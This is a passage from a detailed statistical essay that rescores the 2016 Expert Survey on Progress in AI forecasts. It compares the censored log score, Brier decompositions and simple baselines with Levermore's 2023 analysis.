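Where the integral stops can affect whether a score is proper. In *Countdown Regression*, Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) proposed a ranked score for survival forecasts and claimed it was proper. Its integral stops at the cut-off if the event has not happened by then, but continues to infinity if it has. Probability that a forecaster places after the cut-off can therefore worsen her score if the event happens before the cut-off, and can never improve it if the event happens after. Rindt and colleagues pointed out that, with a fixed cut-off, she does best by claiming to be certain that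 the event will have happened by then.

Suppose the correct curve rises in a straight line to 50% at a ten-year cut-off, then in another straight line to 100% over the next twenty years. Under the rule from *Countdown Regression*, the expected penalty for stating this curve is 2.5 years. The forecaster can cut that by a third, to 1.67 years, by keeping the curve unchanged up to the cut-off and raising it to 100% immediately afterwards. In a simulated example, Rindt and colleagues found an even larger effect, with a score of 3.88 for the true curve and 1.65 for a false one. The fix is to stop counting the penalty at the cut-off for every milestone, whether or not it has happened.

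No rule can score the part of the curve after the cut-off. If two forecasters gave the same probabilities for the best-seller milestone over the first ten years, any rule would give them the same score in 2026, even if one put the median date at 2049 and the other at 2249. Jonkers and colleagues make this point about medicine, where a study that follows patients for two years cannot test a five-year survival probability without extrapolating. In this survey, most of the curve for high-level machine intelligence falls after the cut-off.

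### The censored log score

A log score for dates can use whatever is known about each milestone:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} -\ln f(t) & \text{if it happened at time } t\\[2pt] -\ln\,[F(b)-F(a)] & \text{if it happened between } a \text{ and } b\\[2pt] -\ln\,[1-F(c)] & \text{if it is unmet at the cut-off } c \end{cases}$$

Here *f*(*t*) is the density, the slope of the probability curve at time *t*. Rindt and colleagues proved that the version for exact dates and events that have not happened yet is proper, and so did Yanagisawa (2023) in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*. If the scorer fixes the intervals in advance, for example as calendar years, the earlier proof for a list of outcomes is enough to show that the score is proper.

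Respondents gave Angry Birds an 80% chance of happening within 5.5 years of the survey, but it did not happen, so the penalty is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. For poker, it is better to score an interval than an exact date. The poker milestone happened in 2019, which ran from about 2.6 to 3.6 years after the survey. The straight-line curve rises from 42% to 59.6% over that time, so respondents gave that year a 17.6% chance, and the penalty is −ln 0.176, or 1.74.

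Using an exact date would make the penalty depend on how the curve was interpolated. The curve's slope drops from 20% a year to 16% a year at year three, so moving the event a few weeks across that point would change the penalty from 1.61 to 1.83. The survey's definition of "feasible" is another reason to prefer an interval. Pluribus shows that the milestone was feasible by 2019, but a leading lab might have been able to build such a program earlier. Moving the whole interval back a year still gives a penalty of 1.61, so this uncertainty makes little difference here.

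| Score at 5.5 years | Angry Birds, unmet | Poker, feasible in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score at the cut-off | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Brier score | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Censored log score | 1.61 | 1.74 |

The log score is worse for poker, even though the respondents forecast it much better, because the poker forecast was scored on which of several years the milestone happened in, while the Angry Birds forecast was scored only on whether the milestone happened by the cut-off or later. If we asked only whether the poker milestone happened by 5.5 years, its log penalty would be 0.11. Using months instead of years would add about 2.5 to the penalty for poker and nothing to the penalty for Angry Birds.

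The log scores are useful only for comparing different forecasts of the same milestones, with the same intervals. If the respondents had given dates 50% further into the future, the penalty for poker would have risen from 1.74 to 2.01, and the penalty for Angry Birds would have fallen from 1.61 to 0.57. It is meaningful to compare the two penalties for the same milestone, but not to compare poker's 1.74 with Angry Birds' 1.61. Zobolas and colleagues likewise advise users of the censored log score to look at how it ranks forecasts, not at its absolute size.

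### Forecasts of 0% and 100%

The choice between squared and log penalties is a matter of taste for most forecasts, but it matters a great deal for probabilities near 0% or 100%, because only the log penalty can become infinite. The log penalty is infinite if a curve gives 0% to the interval in which a milestone happens, or reaches 100% while the milestone is still unmet. Avati and colleagues argue that the log score is so harsh on confident mistakes that it pushes forecasts towards excessive caution.

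Averaging gives a panel some protection against an infinite log penalty, because the mean of 40 respondents' probabilities is 0% only if all 40 said 0%. If 39 said 0% and one said 10%, the mean is 0.25%, and the log penalty if the event happens is 6.0. The median of the same answers is 0%, so its penalty would be infinite.

A scorer can avoid infinite log penalties by treating any probability below 1% as 1%. The rule remains proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.1% gets the same expected score by stating any probability up to 1%. With 32 milestones, one outcome that was given 0% but occurred adds 0.14 to the average log penalty if the limit is 1%, and 0.22 if it is 0.1%.

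A related problem, which no limit can solve, is that respondents in 2016 gave no dates beyond their 90% point. If Angry Birds was still unmet ten years after the survey, its forecast probability by then was somewhere between 90% and 100%, but the exact figure is unknown. The Brier penalty would be between 0.81 and 1, while the log penalty could be anything from 2.30 upwards, depending on the shape of the curve the analyst chose. The Brier score is therefore the safer choice for milestones that are well overdue.

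### Milestones that depend on the same advance

All these scores average over 32 milestones, which may not be independent tests. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the respondents expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Five of the ten milestones he judged met were answering factual questions, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no known answer, writing Python code and explaining moves in a game. These all involve producing text or code, so better language models could make several of them achievable at around the same time.

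Suppose a single advance decides all five milestones and has a 30% chance of arriving by the cut-off. A perfectly calibrated forecaster says 30% for each milestone. If the advance arrives, all five happen and her Brier score is 0.49. If it doesn't, none happens and her score is 0.09. Her expected score is 0.21, the same as if the five were independent, so dependence doesn't make the scoring rule improper or bias the average. But her actual score depends much more on luck, because she has in effect made one forecast that is counted five times.

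The real milestones are less closely linked than that, but even weak links matter when there are many of them. If every pair of outcomes among *n* milestones has a correlation of *ρ*, the share that happens is as uncertain as it would be with only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent milestones. For 32 milestones and a correlation of 0.2, that is between four and five. Suppose that each has a 30% chance. The expected number is 9.6, and with independent milestones a range of one standard deviation either way runs from about 7 to 12. With the correlation it runs from about 3 to 17. The survey's answers cannot tell us the true correlation, because respondents forecast each milestone separately and never said how likely two were to arrive together.

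A scorer who wants a margin of error should therefore resample whole groups of milestones, with all the language milestones in one group and all the robotics ones in another. This would give a more realistic margin than resampling milestones one at a time, which is the usual method for independent cases. The 2016 table has only a handful of such groups, so the margin would be wide.

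## The 2023 Brier score for the 2016 survey

Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* on 1 March 2023. He gave the respondents' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 and concluded that they had done "a fairly good job". An unrevised copy of the post still shows 0.19, his figure before he changed two verdicts. He warned that he had written the post quickly and that it had not gone through Rethink Priorities' usual checks. But he included every date and verdict, so anyone can recompute the score and test his choices.

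### Choosing a cut-off and a probability

The survey ran in May and June 2016. Levermore, writing about six and a half years later, compared the public record of February 2023 with what respondents had forecast for 5.5 years after the survey. He used forecasts for a year earlier because a milestone is defined as "feasible" if a leading lab could do the task in less than a year. If a lab showed a working system in February 2023, then in February 2022 it was at most a year away from one, so the milestone was already feasible at about that time.

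A milestone that nobody had publicly met by February 2023 might still have been feasible, so Levermore thought his count of 10 feasible milestones out of 32 was probably too low. His 90% interval for the true number was 7 to 15.

The score is not very sensitive to the exact cut-off. With the same verdicts, his method gives the same score for any cut-off from five years up to just under six. A cut-off of 6.5 years, with no allowance for the missing year, raises the score to 0.23. The whole increase comes from the Angry Birds milestone, whose 90% date was six years after the survey.

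He also needed a probability for each milestone at 5.5 years, but respondents had usually given dates before and after that cut-off. He rounded down to the highest probability whose date had passed. For telephone banking, the median dates were 3 years for a 10% chance and 6 years for 50%, so he used 10%, even though the 50% date was only half a year after the cut-off. For four milestones, even the 10% date fell after the cut-off, so he rounded up to 10%.

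The table lists all 32 milestones with his verdicts. The dates match the medians that AI Impacts published. The interpolated probabilities come from straight lines between those dates, starting from 0% at the time of the survey.

| Milestone | Years to 10% / 50% / 90% | Rounded probability | Interpolated probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 / 3 / 5.5 | 90% | 90% | Met |
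| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2 / 4 / 6 | 50% | 80% | Unmet |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2 / 4.5 / 6.5 | 50% | 70% | Met |
| Beat the best at StarCraft 2 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 50% | 54% | Unmet |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2 / 5 / 10 | 50% | 54% | Unmet |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 3 / 5 / 10 | 50% | 54% | Met |
| Answer simple factual questions | 3 / 5 / 10 | 50% | 54% | Met |
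| Fold laundry | 2 / 5.5 / 10 | 50% | 50% | Unmet |
| Provide telephone banking | 3 / 6 / 10 | 10% | 43% | Unmet |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2 / 7 / 15 | 10% | 38% | Unmet |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 3 / 7 / 15 | 10% | 35% | Unmet |
| Win at Go with a human's amount of practice | 3.5 / 8.5 / 19.5 | 10% | 26% | Unmet |
| Write simple Python code | 3 / 10 / 20 | 10% | 24% | Met |
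| Recognise an object seen once | 4.5 / 8 / 20 | 10% | 21% | Unmet |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 4 / 10 / 17.5 | 10% | 20% | Met |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 5 / 10 / 20 | 10% | 14% | Met |
| Transcribe speech | 5 / 10 / 20 | 10% | 14% | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10% | 14% | Met |
| Explain moves in a game | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10% | 14% | Met |
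| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10% | 14% | Unmet |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10% | 14% | Unmet |
| Play a random new computer game | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10% | 14% | Unmet |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10% | 14% | Unmet |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10% | 14% | Unmet |
| Win a 5 km street race on two legs | 5 / 10 / 20 | 10% | 14% | Unmet |
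| Compose a top-forty song | 5 / 10 / 20 | 10% | 14% | Unmet |
| Imitate a particular singer's songs | 5 / 10 / 20 | 10% | 14% | Unmet |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 5 / 10 / 20 | 10% | 14% | Unmet |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 10 / 20 / 50 | 10% | 5.5% | Unmet |
| Write a best-seller | 10 / 30 / 50 | 10% | 5.5% | Unmet |
| Prove publishable theorems | 10 / 50 / 90 | 10% | 5.5% | Unmet |
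| Match the best at the Putnam mathematics competition | 15 / 35 / 55 | 10% | 4% | Unmet |

### Rebuilding the 0.21

After rounding, there are only three different forecasts, so the whole calculation fits in a few lines:

| Rounded probability | Milestones | Met | Share met | Sum of Brier penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
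| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 31% | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which agrees with the published figure.

The six milestones that happened despite a forecast of 10% account for 4.86 of the 6.80 total, or 71%. The seven forecast at 50% contribute 0.25 each whether or not they happened, so they cannot be used to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

Four of the six heavily penalised milestones are text and code tasks that may all have been met because language models improved. If those models had arrived somewhat later and all four milestones had been unmet at the cut-off, the same forecasts would have had penalties totalling 3.60 and a score of 0.11. A large part of the 0.21 therefore depends on timing, so the score is weak evidence of the respondents' skill or lack of it.

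### Calibration in three bins

Levermore's own calibration chart uses the same three groups. Of the 24 milestones given a 10% chance, six (25%) happened. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the events independent, six or more would happen only about one time in 36, so on its face this is a poor result. The other two groups are too small to draw much from. Three of the seven milestones given a 50% chance happened, which is as close to half as seven events allow, and the one milestone given a 90% chance happened, as expected.

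But respondents' interpolated probabilities for those 24 milestones averaged 17% rather than 10%. That implies about four successes, and six is only about one standard deviation more. Rounding therefore accounts for much of the apparent miscalibration at the low end.

Interpolation has the opposite effect in the top group, raising the average probability for the seven milestones in the 50% group to 59%. That implies about four successes, but only three happened. The respondents were somewhat too pessimistic about milestones they thought unlikely and somewhat too optimistic about those they thought likely, although chance could explain either error.

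These errors nearly cancel in the total. Levermore judged that ten milestones had happened. He estimated by eye that respondents had expected about nine, and straight-line interpolation gives 9.2. (The rounded probabilities imply only 6.8, which matches the sum of the Brier penalties by coincidence.) By his verdicts, the respondents had the overall pace about right, but the close totals don't show that they knew which milestones would come first.

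### Did rounding penalise the experts?

Levermore says that rounding down "unfairly penalises" the respondents for imprecision. He appears to estimate the penalty at 5–10% of the Brier score, but the footnote that gives this figure is garbled. He recommends estimating the full curves instead, and the table's interpolated column is a simple attempt at this.

The result does not support him, because interpolating the probabilities raises the total penalty from 6.80 to 6.92 and makes the Brier score very slightly worse, at 0.216. The penalties for the 24 low forecasts fall from 5.04 to 4.93 because the six surprises get slightly higher probabilities, but the penalties for the seven middle forecasts rise from 1.75 to 1.99.

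The Angry Birds milestone causes this. Rounding turned its 80% forecast into a 50% one, which cut the penalty for a failed prediction from 0.64 to 0.25. Without that milestone, interpolation would improve the score from 0.211 to 0.203, roughly the 5% that Levermore had in mind. His general argument is sound, but in this data rounding happened to help the Angry Birds forecast more than it hurt all the others it made worse.

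The difference between 0.2125 and 0.216 is also too small to rely on, because straight lines are only one way to fill the gaps between dates. A gamma curve through the first two Angry Birds answers gives about 76% at the cut-off instead of 80%, and that change alone would remove more than half of the difference. For the common answers of 5 and 10 years, the same kind of curve gives 13% instead of 14%, so most of the table would hardly change.

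The log score does support Levermore's complaint, at 0.65 for the rounded forecasts and 0.63 for the interpolated ones. Raising a forecast from 10% to 14% for a milestone that is then reached lowers the log score by 0.34 but the Brier score by only 0.07, so the log score gives more credit for the small amounts of probability that rounding discarded. Neither version is far below the 0.69 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

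### What a calibrated forecaster would have scored

A Brier score of 0.216 is hard to interpret alone, because even perfect calibration leaves some penalty. If each interpolated probability *p*ᵢ were exactly right, the expected score would be

$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}p_i(1-p_i)\approx 0.152$$

The actual score would vary around this by luck. A milestone's penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it does not, and these differ by 1 − 2*p*. If the milestones are independent, the standard deviation of the average is therefore

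$$\frac{1}{32}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{32}p_i(1-p_i)(1-2p_i)^2}\approx 0.037$$

The observed score is 0.064 above the expected one, or about 1.75 standard deviations. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score at least that badly roughly one time in 25. This is mild evidence that the forecasts were worse than their stated probabilities implied.

It becomes much weaker if the milestones depend on each other. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of outcomes, the standard deviation almost doubles and the gap shrinks to about 0.9 standard deviations. A gap at least that large would occur nearly one time in five. The four text and code milestones make a correlation of zero implausible.

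The ten milestones that happened had an average interpolated probability of 37%, and the 22 that did not had an average of 25%. If the probabilities had been calibrated, the expected averages would have been about 47% and 21%. Respondents gave higher probabilities on average to the milestones that happened, but the gap was 12 percentage points, about half the gap expected from calibrated forecasts.

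Levermore's favourable reading rests largely on how shifted and shuffled versions of the same forecasts would have scored. The calculation here tests whether the forecasts were as good as their own probabilities implied. Forecasts can pass this test and fail the comparison with those alternatives, or the reverse.

### Whose forecast this was

Levermore calculated the score from three medians for each milestone, those of the respondents' 10%, 50% and 90% dates, which may come from different people. The 19.5 years for Go is presumably the midpoint between two respondents' answers. Most of these medians are based on fewer than about 20 people, so replacing a few respondents could have shifted several of them.

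People also tend to choose round numbers, and this carries over to the medians. Thirteen of the 32 milestones have the same first two dates, 5 and 10 years, so their forecasts are identical up to the cut-off. Four of the thirteen happened. Some respondents may well have thought that explaining a game would be easier than winning a street race on two legs, but few compared the two because each person considered only four milestones. The medians don't show any such view, so no scoring rule applied to them could reward it.

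The survey's published forecast, which averages fitted curves from both forms of the question, is a different object. The pooled curves of Grace and colleagues reach 50% later than the medians do for several milestones near the cut-off:

| Milestone | Years to 50%, median answer | Years to 50%, pooled curve | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 4 | 3 | Unmet |
| Poker | 3 | 3.6 | Met |
| Laundry | 5.5 | 5.6 | Unmet |
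| StarCraft 2 | 5 | 6 | Unmet |
| Sorting long lists | 5 | 6.2 | Met |
| Atari after 20 minutes' play | 5 | 6.6 | Unmet |
| Simple factual questions | 5 | 7.2 | Met |

At 5.5 years, the pooled forecast gave less than 50% to five milestones that the medians put at 50% or more. These lower probabilities would improve the score on the three milestones that were unmet and worsen it on the two that were met, so the effects would partly offset each other. The pooled curve for Angry Birds reached 50% a year earlier than the median answer, which may have made that error worse. Without the rest of each curve, we cannot tell whether the published forecast would have scored above or below 0.21.

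Nobody appears to have published a score for those fitted curves, or for individual respondents, since Levermore's post. Adamczewski released code with the 2023 answers, which would make such scoring possible for that round as its milestones come due. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, still recommends that forecasters start tracking the calibration of machine learning researchers on near-term questions.

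## Comparison with simple baselines

A Brier score of 0.21 can be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, anyone can score 0.01 by forecasting a 1% chance of rain every day. On tosses of a fair coin, nobody can expect to beat 0.25. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, found that average Brier scores on Metaculus, a forecasting website, also vary a lot between question categories, with a 5th percentile of 0.037.

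The units are another obstacle, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, because few people have any feeling for squared probabilities. They propose a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. Perfect foresight gets 100% and saying 50% to everything gets 50%. The 2016 survey gets 54%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, get 70.6% on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting. But they answered different questions, and their score includes an adjustment for difficulty, so the gap of 17 points tells us little about the AI researchers. (The index is best kept for reporting. Its inventors call it strictly proper, but on a single question it depends only on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration.)

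The scores are more informative when compared with what simple forecasts would have scored on the same 32 milestones. The figures below are calculated from Levermore's table and use his verdicts throughout.

### One probability for every milestone

The simplest forecaster gives every milestone the same probability *p*. Since 10 of the 32 milestones were met, her score is

$$\frac{10}{32}(1-p)^2+\frac{22}{32}p^2=\left(p-\frac{10}{32}\right)^2+\frac{10}{32}\cdot\frac{22}{32}$$

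The last term is 0.215, so no constant forecast can score better than that. The base-rate forecast of 31% gets exactly this score.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for everything | 0.313 | infinite |
| 10% for everything | 0.260 | 0.792 |
| 25% for everything | 0.219 | 0.631 |
| 31% for everything (base rate) | 0.215 | 0.621 |
| 50% for everything | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Respondents, rounded probabilities | 0.213 | 0.646 |
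| Respondents, interpolated probabilities | 0.216 | 0.626 |

With Levermore's rounded probabilities, the respondents' Brier score is 0.002 better than the base rate's. With interpolated probabilities, it is worse by a similar amount. Their log score is worse than the base rate's in both cases. Even forecasting 25% for every milestone gives a better log score than the rounded forecasts, because each of the six milestones that were met despite a 10% forecast receives a penalty of 2.30.

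The respondents' lead of 0.002 over the base rate is also tiny compared with the noise. Their 32 Brier penalties range from 0.01 to 0.81 and have a standard deviation of 0.31, so the standard error of their score is about 0.054 (0.31/√32). That puts them only 0.7 standard errors ahead of someone who always says 50%. The comparison with the base rate is a little more precise, because some unexpected outcomes raise the penalties of both forecasts. The milestone-by-milestone differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, so their average has a standard error of about 0.036, fifteen times the respondents' lead. A lead this small would reach two standard errors only with about 30,000 independent milestones.

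These standard errors treat the milestones as independent, so the true ones are probably larger.

The tie with the base rate is therefore only weak evidence about the respondents' skill, in either direction. Even if their interpolated probabilities had been exactly right, their expected lead over the base rate would have been about 0.05, which is less than two standard errors. With 32 milestones, real skill of this size would often go undetected.

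### What a forecaster could have used in 2016

The base-rate forecast relies on hindsight. In 2016 there was no earlier survey round to supply a figure, so anyone choosing a constant would have had to guess. The guess could have been rough, since any number between 23% and 40% would have scored within 0.01 of the respondents. A pessimistic guess of 10% would have scored clearly worse, as would a guess of 50% made for lack of any information.

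A fairer version of the same test uses only the 2016 survey's own answers. The respondents' interpolated probabilities average 29%. Assigning 29% to every milestone, including laundry, poker and theorem proving, gives a Brier score of 0.2155, against 0.2163 for the respondents' separate forecasts. The log scores are 0.623 and 0.626.

The differences are negligible, but they favor the baselines, so they don't show that the respondents' opinions about particular milestones were valuable. This result depends on interpolation. The rounded probabilities average only 21%, and a flat 21% forecast scores 0.225, which is worse than the rounded forecasts.

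Another option was to extrapolate trends. Miles Brundage, a researcher who published forecasts of AI progress, thought his median forecast for Atari games had gone well and concluded that quantifying and extrapolating progress might be worth much more effort. He then assigned probabilities to a set of predictions for 2017 and scored them a year later. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22, which he calls slightly better than chance. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate numbers, and worse where he relied on a few bullish experts or a vague sense that a subfield was "hot".

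He forecast different events over a single year, so his score of 0.22 doesn't show that he was about as good as the survey's respondents. His account of where he went wrong is more useful here. Extrapolation needs a series of past measurements, which existed for Atari scores but would have been much harder to find for laundry folding or history essays. A forecaster in 2016 could probably have used trends for some of the games and would have needed something cruder for the rest, such as Laplace's rule, which also serves as a baseline for Metaculus.

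### Splitting the score into three parts

Murphy's decomposition, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, separates the calibration and discrimination that the Brier score combines. It sorts the events into groups that received the same forecast. If group *k* has *n*ₖ milestones, a forecast of *f*ₖ and a share *ō*ₖ that were met, and *ō* is the share met overall, then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

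The calibration error is large if the share of milestones met in each group is far from the group's forecast. Discrimination is large if that share differs a lot between groups, and it lowers the Brier score. The outcome variance depends only on the events and equals the Brier score of the base-rate forecast.

| Rounded forecast | Milestones | Share met | Added to calibration error | Added to discrimination |
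|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 25% | 0.0169 | 0.0029 |
| 50% | 7 | 43% | 0.0011 | 0.0029 |
| 90% | 1 | 100% | 0.0003 | 0.0148 |
| All | 32 | 31% | 0.0183 | 0.0206 |

The respondents' Brier score is their calibration error minus their discrimination plus the outcome variance, or 0.0183 − 0.0206 + 0.2148 = 0.2125. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful if its discrimination is greater than its calibration error, which is the same as beating the base rate. The respondents' forecasts meet this test by 0.002. Forecasters often state this margin as a skill score, the percentage by which a forecast improves on the outcome variance. The respondents' skill score is 1.1%.

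Siegert gives an example of how easily a well-informed forecaster can fail this test. An event's true chance is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The forecaster states it correctly in the first five cases but says 100% whenever it is 55%. This one exaggeration gives her a calibration error of 0.034, which exceeds her discrimination of 0.029, so she scores worse than someone who says 30% every time and knows nothing about individual cases.

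The survey respondents narrowly beat the base rate, but only because of one milestone. Winning the World Series of Poker was the only milestone in the 90% group, and it accounts for 72% of the discrimination. In a group of one, the share of milestones achieved can only be 0% or 100%, so it will always be very different from the average. On the other 31 milestones, the respondents score worse than the base rate, 0.219 against 0.206, although the gap is still smaller than the standard error. It would be unfair to drop their best forecast and keep their worst, but one milestone is too little evidence to claim that they could tell likely milestones from unlikely ones.

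Small groups also inflate both the calibration error and the discrimination. Even if the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, the share of milestones reached would differ between groups by chance, and the formula would count this difference as discrimination. Siegert gives Ferro and Fricker's correction, which subtracts an estimate of this effect. It reduces the calibration error from 0.018 to 0.003 and the discrimination from 0.021 to 0.013, and raises the outcome variance slightly, to 0.222.

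The corrected discrimination is less than the 0.015 that poker alone contributes. Poker's contribution is uncorrected because the correction needs at least two milestones in a group, and poker is alone in its group. The other 31 milestones therefore add nothing to the corrected discrimination. The corrected calibration error is small, so much of the respondents' apparent miscalibration could also be due to chance.

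These estimates are imprecise. When Siegert simulated his example with 250 forecasts per trial, the standard deviation across trials was still 0.012 for the calibration error and 0.008 for the discrimination. With only 32 milestones, the difference between 0.018 and 0.021 means very little.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that the discrimination term also ignores direction, so someone who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't gets the maximum. Only the calibration error shows the mistake. Here the share of milestones met rises with the forecast, from 25% to 43% to 100%, so the respondents' discrimination is at least in the right direction.

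### The cost of varying the forecasts

Murphy's method works poorly on the interpolated probabilities, because twelve of the fifteen groups would contain a single milestone. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes a decomposition by Yates that needs no groups and whose parts it considers easier to understand. With two of the parts combined, it is

$$\text{Brier}=\bar o(1-\bar o)+(\bar p-\bar o)^2+\text{Var}(p)-2\,\text{Cov}(p,o)$$

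The second term penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average. The third term is the variance of the forecasts, which penalizes giving different probabilities to different milestones. The last term improves the score if the forecaster gave higher probabilities to the milestones that were met.

| | Rounded | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | 0.2148 | 0.2148 |
| Average too low | +0.0100 | +0.0007 |
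| Variance of the forecasts | +0.0423 | +0.0520 |
| Agreement with outcomes | −0.0547 | −0.0512 |
| Brier score | 0.2125 | 0.2163 |

Interpolation removes nearly all of the penalty for forecasts that are too low on average. But it also spreads the forecasts out, partly by raising the Angry Birds forecast to 80%, and the net effect of the spread is then to worsen the score slightly.

The respondents knew something about individual milestones, but they varied their probabilities about twice as much as that knowledge justified. Moving every interpolated forecast halfway towards the average of 29% improves the score from 0.216 to 0.203, which beats the base rate. That adjustment uses hindsight, and 0.203 is still within the noise, so it describes what went wrong in these forecasts but would be risky to apply as a correction to the next survey.

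### Shuffled forecasts

Levermore tested the respondents' knowledge of individual milestones by randomly reassigning their forecast dates among the milestones, so that laundry might get the dates for poker. The shuffled forecast scored 0.31, much worse than the real one. He took this as slight evidence that the respondents were generally accurate about which areas of AI would progress fastest.

He made only one random draw, though, and a different draw would have given a different score. The average over all possible shuffles is easy to calculate. A shuffle doesn't change the first three terms of Yates's decomposition, and it makes the last term zero on average. The expected score for the rounded forecasts is therefore

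$$0.2148+0.0100+0.0423\approx 0.267$$

Levermore's comparison roughly doubled the respondents' advantage, from 0.055 to 0.10. About one shuffle in six scores 0.31 or worse, so his draw was not especially rare.

The full set of shuffles also gives a significance test. If the respondents had no idea which milestones would come first, their real forecasts would be like a random shuffle. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts, and three-quarters of those are exact ties, because the rounded forecasts take only three values. With the interpolated forecasts, which have far fewer ties, the share is roughly one in ten. By the usual standards this is suggestive evidence at best, and the links between milestones weaken it further.

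Levermore's conclusion about areas of AI is also somewhat at odds with his own finding that the respondents misjudged the pace of progress in several of them, including coding and robotics. The shuffle tests all 32 milestones together, so a forecaster could pass it by getting poker and image grouping right while misjudging whole fields.

### What a random forecaster would score

Readers of Levermore's post disagreed about whether a Brier score of 0.21 was better than random guessing, because they had different kinds of guessing in mind. One comment gave 0.25 as the score both for always saying 50% and for choosing 0% or 100% by coin toss. The coin-toss method would actually score 0.5, since half of the forecasts would have a penalty of 0 and half a penalty of 1.

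If a guesser's probabilities average 50% and are independent of the outcomes, the expected Brier score is 0.25 plus the variance of the guesses. All the proposed figures follow from this formula.

| How the guesser picks a probability | Variance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Any number from 0% to 100%, equally likely | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 10%, 50% or 90%, equally likely | 0.107 | 0.36 |
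| 0% or 100%, by tossing a coin | 0.25 | 0.50 |

These scores don't depend on how many milestones were met. The figure of 0.36 is a very weak standard, although it seems to suit a survey that asked for dates at those three probabilities. It assumes a guesser who says 90% a third of the time, while only one in 32 of the respondents' rounded forecasts is 90%. The shuffle's 0.267 is a better benchmark for random guessing because it keeps the respondents' general caution and removes only their opinions about which milestones were more likely to be met.

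### Shifted dates

Levermore also asked whether the respondents had been too optimistic or too pessimistic about the overall pace of AI. He multiplied or divided all their dates by 1.2 or 1.5 and scored the resulting forecasts. This scaling keeps the milestones in the same order, so it mainly tests timing.

Anyone can repeat Levermore's calculation from his table with the rounding he describes. Making every date 1.5 times later is equivalent to reading the original forecasts at 3.7 years instead of 5.5. By then only poker had reached its 50% date, so poker gets 50% and every other milestone gets 10%. The penalties add up to 7.76, or 0.243 per milestone, which is lower than Levermore's published figure.

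| Dates | Levermore's figure | His rounding applied to his table | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 in the text, 0.26 in the summary | 0.243 | 0.231 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.233 | 0.218 |
| Unchanged | 0.21 | 0.213 | 0.216 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.230 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.253 | 0.246 |

In the interpolated column, a forecast stays at 90% once its 90% date has passed. The post doesn't explain why its shifted scores are higher than the recalculated ones, although the two methods agree on the unshifted score.

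The unshifted forecast scores best in every column, which supports Levermore's view that the respondents had the overall pace about right. But his figures exaggerate how much worse the alternatives were. In his figures, a shift of 1.5 in either direction scores worse than forecasting 50% for everything, while in the recalculation only the shift to sooner dates does, and only slightly.

With interpolated probabilities, making every date 20% later worsens the score by only 0.002. In the rounded version, three of the four gaps are smaller than their standard errors, and the fourth, for dates 1.5 times sooner, is about 1.7 standard errors. Levermore suggested trusting estimates less if they differ from the respondents' dates by more than a factor of 1.5. These results are modest evidence against much sooner dates and weaker evidence against later ones.

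The shifted scores depend on very few milestones, because a shift matters only if it carries a milestone past one of its three dates. Under the rounding rule, making the dates 20% later changes the forecasts for only six of the 32 milestones. Three of the six (StarCraft 2, laundry and the Atari games after 20 minutes' play) were unmet, so the later dates improve their scores. The other three were met, so the later dates worsen their scores, mostly because of two milestones, sorting long lists and answering simple factual questions. If Levermore had judged either of those two unmet, the later dates would have scored better than the respondents' own.

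## How much the score depends on who judges the milestones

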